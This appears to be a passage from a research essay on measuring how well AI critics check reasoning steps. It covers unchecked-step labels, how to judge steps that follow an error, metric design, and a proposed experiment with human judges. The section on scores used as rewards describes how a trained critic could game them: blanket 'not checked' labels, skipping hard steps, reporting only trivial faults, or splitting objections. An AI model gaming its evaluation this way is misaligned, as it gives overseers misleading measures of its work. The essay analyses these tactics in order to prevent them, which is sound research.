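Unchecked steps are just as easy to confuse with accepted ones. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns that when a verifier fails to break a claim, it "does not certify it". Some human reviewers already make this distinction. Review Commons, a peer-review service, asks referees to name any parts of a paper they lack the expertise to evaluate. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the category "verification incomplete" for checking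 that was too shallow to support a judgment either way. It applies this category to a proof for which one reviewer recommended minor revision and another major revision, although neither had confirmed an error.

The labels are not proof that a critic did the checking it reports. A scorer can check only whether the accepted steps are sound, and most steps are, so a critic could usually be right without checking. In one of the weaker pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, reviewers called 30 to 75 percent of the correct rejections "lucky" because the reasoning lacked the work needed to justify them. Correct acceptances could be lucky in the same way.

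### Judging the steps after an error

A scope statement has to cover the steps that follow a mistake, and researchers label those steps in incompatible ways. In the earlier cosine problem, step 3 dropped a minus sign and gave cos(−28°). Step 4 correctly rewrote this as cos 28°, and step 5 derived *n* = 28 from that.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) would discard steps 4 and 5, because it keeps nothing after the first error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) would mark both steps wrong, because they build on the mistake without correcting it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong only if it uses the error to advance the argument. It would mark step 5 wrong but might accept step 4 as a restatement.

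The proposed measure instead assumes the faulty step is correct and checks whether the later step follows from it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* judges each module in a similar way. Under the proposed measure, steps 4 and 5 would both count as sound. If step 5 contained a separate arithmetic mistake, the critic would get credit for finding that too.

This rule needs two safeguards. First, the critic has to write that step 5 follows *if step 3 is granted*, and say separately that the answer is wrong. Otherwise a reader may mistake conditional approval for unconditional approval. In 84.1 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs collected by Rahman and colleagues, the last step looked correct by itself. AI judges can also give too much credit for work that follows a mistake. In an example from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), an expert gave a student's trigonometry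 solution 2 points out of 14, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 11.

Second, "follows" has to mean that the reason given for the step supports it. In formal logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so granting a false step could make any later step valid. The reviewer should therefore check whether the author's own inference would be sound, not whether some derivation exists.

Annotators may also disagree about which errors are new. Rahman and colleagues had two AI judges classify errors as new or inherited from an earlier error. The judges' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an answer key for this measure would probably need several human annotators.

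### Two critics with the same verdicts

Suppose 100 arguments have ten steps each, and 50 of them contain one wrong step. Critics A and B each object to 40 of the flawed arguments and 8 of the sound ones, naming one step each time. Both therefore give the right verdict on 40 + 42 = 82 arguments, but A names the wrong step in only 15 of the flawed arguments, while B names it in 34.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
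|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Objection precision | 15/48 = 31% | 34/48 = 71% |
| Flawed arguments with the error located | 15/50 = 30% | 34/50 = 68% |
| Sound arguments cleared | 42/50 = 84% | 42/50 = 84% |
| Harmonic mean of the last two rows | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Errors wrongly cleared, if the critic accepts every step it does not dispute | 35/50 | 16/50 |

Precision here includes the eight false alarms on sound arguments, which would not appear in a test without clean copies. For papers without numbered steps, the figures would also depend on whether the scorer matched locations strictly or inclusively.

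The last row depends on how the critics label the steps they don't object to. B fails to name the error in 16 flawed arguments, objecting to a different step in 6 and raising no objection in 10. If it accepts every step it does not dispute, it wrongly clears all 16 errors. If it instead marks the faulty step "not checked" in 9 of these arguments, it wrongly clears only 7. The other rows stay the same because B's verdicts and objections do not change.

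Whether those nine labels are better than chance depends on how many sound steps B also marks "not checked". B leaves 952 steps undisputed. If it marks 100 of them "not checked", a random choice of 100 would include fewer than two of the 16 errors on average, so including nine would show that B can identify some of the places where it might be wrong. If it marks 536, a random choice would also include about nine on average.

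#### Why plain step accuracy misleads

A simpler score, the share of all steps that a critic labels correctly, can be high even when the critic is always wrong about where the error is. Suppose each flawed argument has ten steps, one of them faulty, and the critic always accepts the faulty step and objects to a sound one. It labels the other eight steps correctly, so it is 80 percent accurate.

On the 100 arguments, a critic that accepts every step without reading it would be 95.0 percent accurate. Critic A, which locates 15 errors, would score lower, at 93.2 percent, and B would score only two points higher, at 97.0 percent.

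Dividing the wrongly cleared errors by all accepted steps has a similar weakness. Sixteen errors among 952 accepted steps is only 1.7 percent, which sounds safe even though B approved about a third of the errors. The main figure should be the share of faulty steps that the critic cleared. Measuring it also requires a large test set, because with 7 of 50 errors wrongly cleared, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 27 percent.

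#### Measuring without an answer key

In real use, nobody knows where all the errors are, but experts can check a sample of what a critic accepted. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI verifier accepted 14,274 claims in answers based on European cardiology guidelines. Experts examined 100 of them without seeing the verifier's judgments and found five that were wrong. One of the five gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170.

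The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second AI judge had disputed. After correcting for this, the estimated error rate was 3.2 percent, or about 450 wrong claims in all. Of the accepted claims that the second judge had disputed, 27.3 percent were wrong, compared with 2.2 percent of accepted claims chosen at random. Disagreement between critics is therefore a good guide to which accepted claims a person should recheck. This method estimates how many accepted claims are wrong, but researchers still need test cases with a known number of errors to find the share of all errors that a critic accepts.

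### When the scores become rewards

A critic trained on any one of these scores could learn to raise it without becoming more useful. The easiest way to avoid wrongly clearing steps is to mark everything "not checked", which reporting coverage would reveal. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, one tool gave no judgment on 154 of 1,119 citations. Leaving such citations out of the score raised its detection rate from 82.0 to 99.2 percent.

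During training, a reward for correct acceptances can serve the same purpose. Suppose that a correct acceptance earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and "not checked" earns nothing. If the critic thinks a step is sound with probability *p*, accepting it pays when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 9, the critic should accept a step when it is more than 90 percent sure. But 950 of the 1,000 steps in the example are sound, so a critic that accepts everything without reading it earns 950 − 9 × 50 = 500 points. This strategy loses points only when the penalty *c* is above 19. With *c* = 30, accepting everything loses 550 points, and a careful critic should accept a step only when it is about 97 percent sure. Scout's per-step reward also gives nothing for accepting every step of a flawed run.

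A critic could also skip only the hardest steps, which would barely reduce its coverage. *InfoAgent* reports a separate rate of UNKNOWN labels for critical requirements. The equivalent here would be to report coverage separately for the steps on which the conclusion depends.

A critic could raise its precision by reporting only trivial faults that it detects with high confidence, such as typos. In the system built by Nie and colleagues, a validator labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. Measuring recall only on substantial errors would remove the benefit of this strategy, because a critic that reported only typos would have a recall of zero. But someone has to decide which errors are substantial, and experts often disagree about how serious a fault is.

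A critic can also raise its precision by splitting one fault into several objections. If it makes one right objection and one wrong one, dividing the right one into three raises its precision from 50 to 75 percent. *Twice-Told Critiques* has a suitable counting rule, in which one claim is one distinct problem that the reviewed paper's authors would answer with one fix or one reply. Restatements count once, and a long comment counts as several claims only if its parts need different fixes. The rule also stops a critic from hiding a wrong objection by bundling it with a right one. The single-issue rating used by Cooper and colleagues would not prevent splitting, because three critiques that repeat the same point could each keep to a single issue.

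These measures work only if developers apply them together. A reviewer could, for example, score well on coverage alone by accepting work carelessly, or on recall alone by objecting to everything. Combining the measures into one number requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one wrongly cleared error, and the answer will differ between a student's proof and medical device software.

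### An experiment with human judges

Better scores would not show that scope statements help anyone. To find out, researchers could train two critics from the same base model, on the same arguments and with the same amount of computation. One would write only objections, and the other would also label every step. People would then judge arguments with known errors, mixed with sound ones, in one of five conditions:

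| Critic's training | What the judge sees besides the argument |
|---|---|
| No critic | Nothing |
| Without scope statements | Objections |
| With scope statements | Objections only |
| With scope statements | Objections and all labels |
| With scope statements | Objections and the list of unchecked steps |

The third condition separates the possible benefit of training a critic to label every step from that of showing judges the labels. The training might improve the critic's objections even if nobody reads the labels. If judges do no better with the labels than without them, any gain over the critic trained without scope statements comes from the training.

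The last condition is there because approvals may do harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten conditions in which people checked facts in AI-written sentences, each with a different group. The table shows how accurate people were on sentences where the AI had low confidence.

| What people saw | AI's judgment right | AI's judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
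| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's judgments | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

A scope statement is a list of judgments, so it could have the same effect as the one shown in the last row. Judges might do better when the steps the critic accepted are sound and worse when one of them is faulty. A list of unchecked steps would direct judges' attention without giving them an opinion on whether those steps are right.

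The main outcome should be whether the judge correctly decides if the argument establishes its conclusion. Researchers should also record which step the judge blames and how long the decision takes. They could adapt a measure of over-reliance from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns the review of court cases. This measure counts the cases in which people with assistance followed a wrong recommendation and people without it reached the right answer. Here, the wrong recommendation would be to accept a faulty step.

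Asking judges whether they agree with the critic would not be enough, because people may notice a critic's mistake and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments, but they revised their own ratings almost as often after correct assessments (17 percent) as after incorrect ones (21 percent).

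Researchers would need about 1,100 independent decisions per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 80 percent in judges' accuracy. Jain and colleagues collected roughly 2,600 ratings per condition, so an experiment of this size is feasible. Wrongly cleared errors would be much rarer, so researchers should include extra cases of them, or the experiment could show an average benefit while missing the harm from these errors.

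The experiment should also be repeated with practised judges. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with people from the same pool, who had become better at the task, the quoted evidence no longer helped. Showing the AI's full reasoning, judgments and confidence made people less accurate than they were without assistance.
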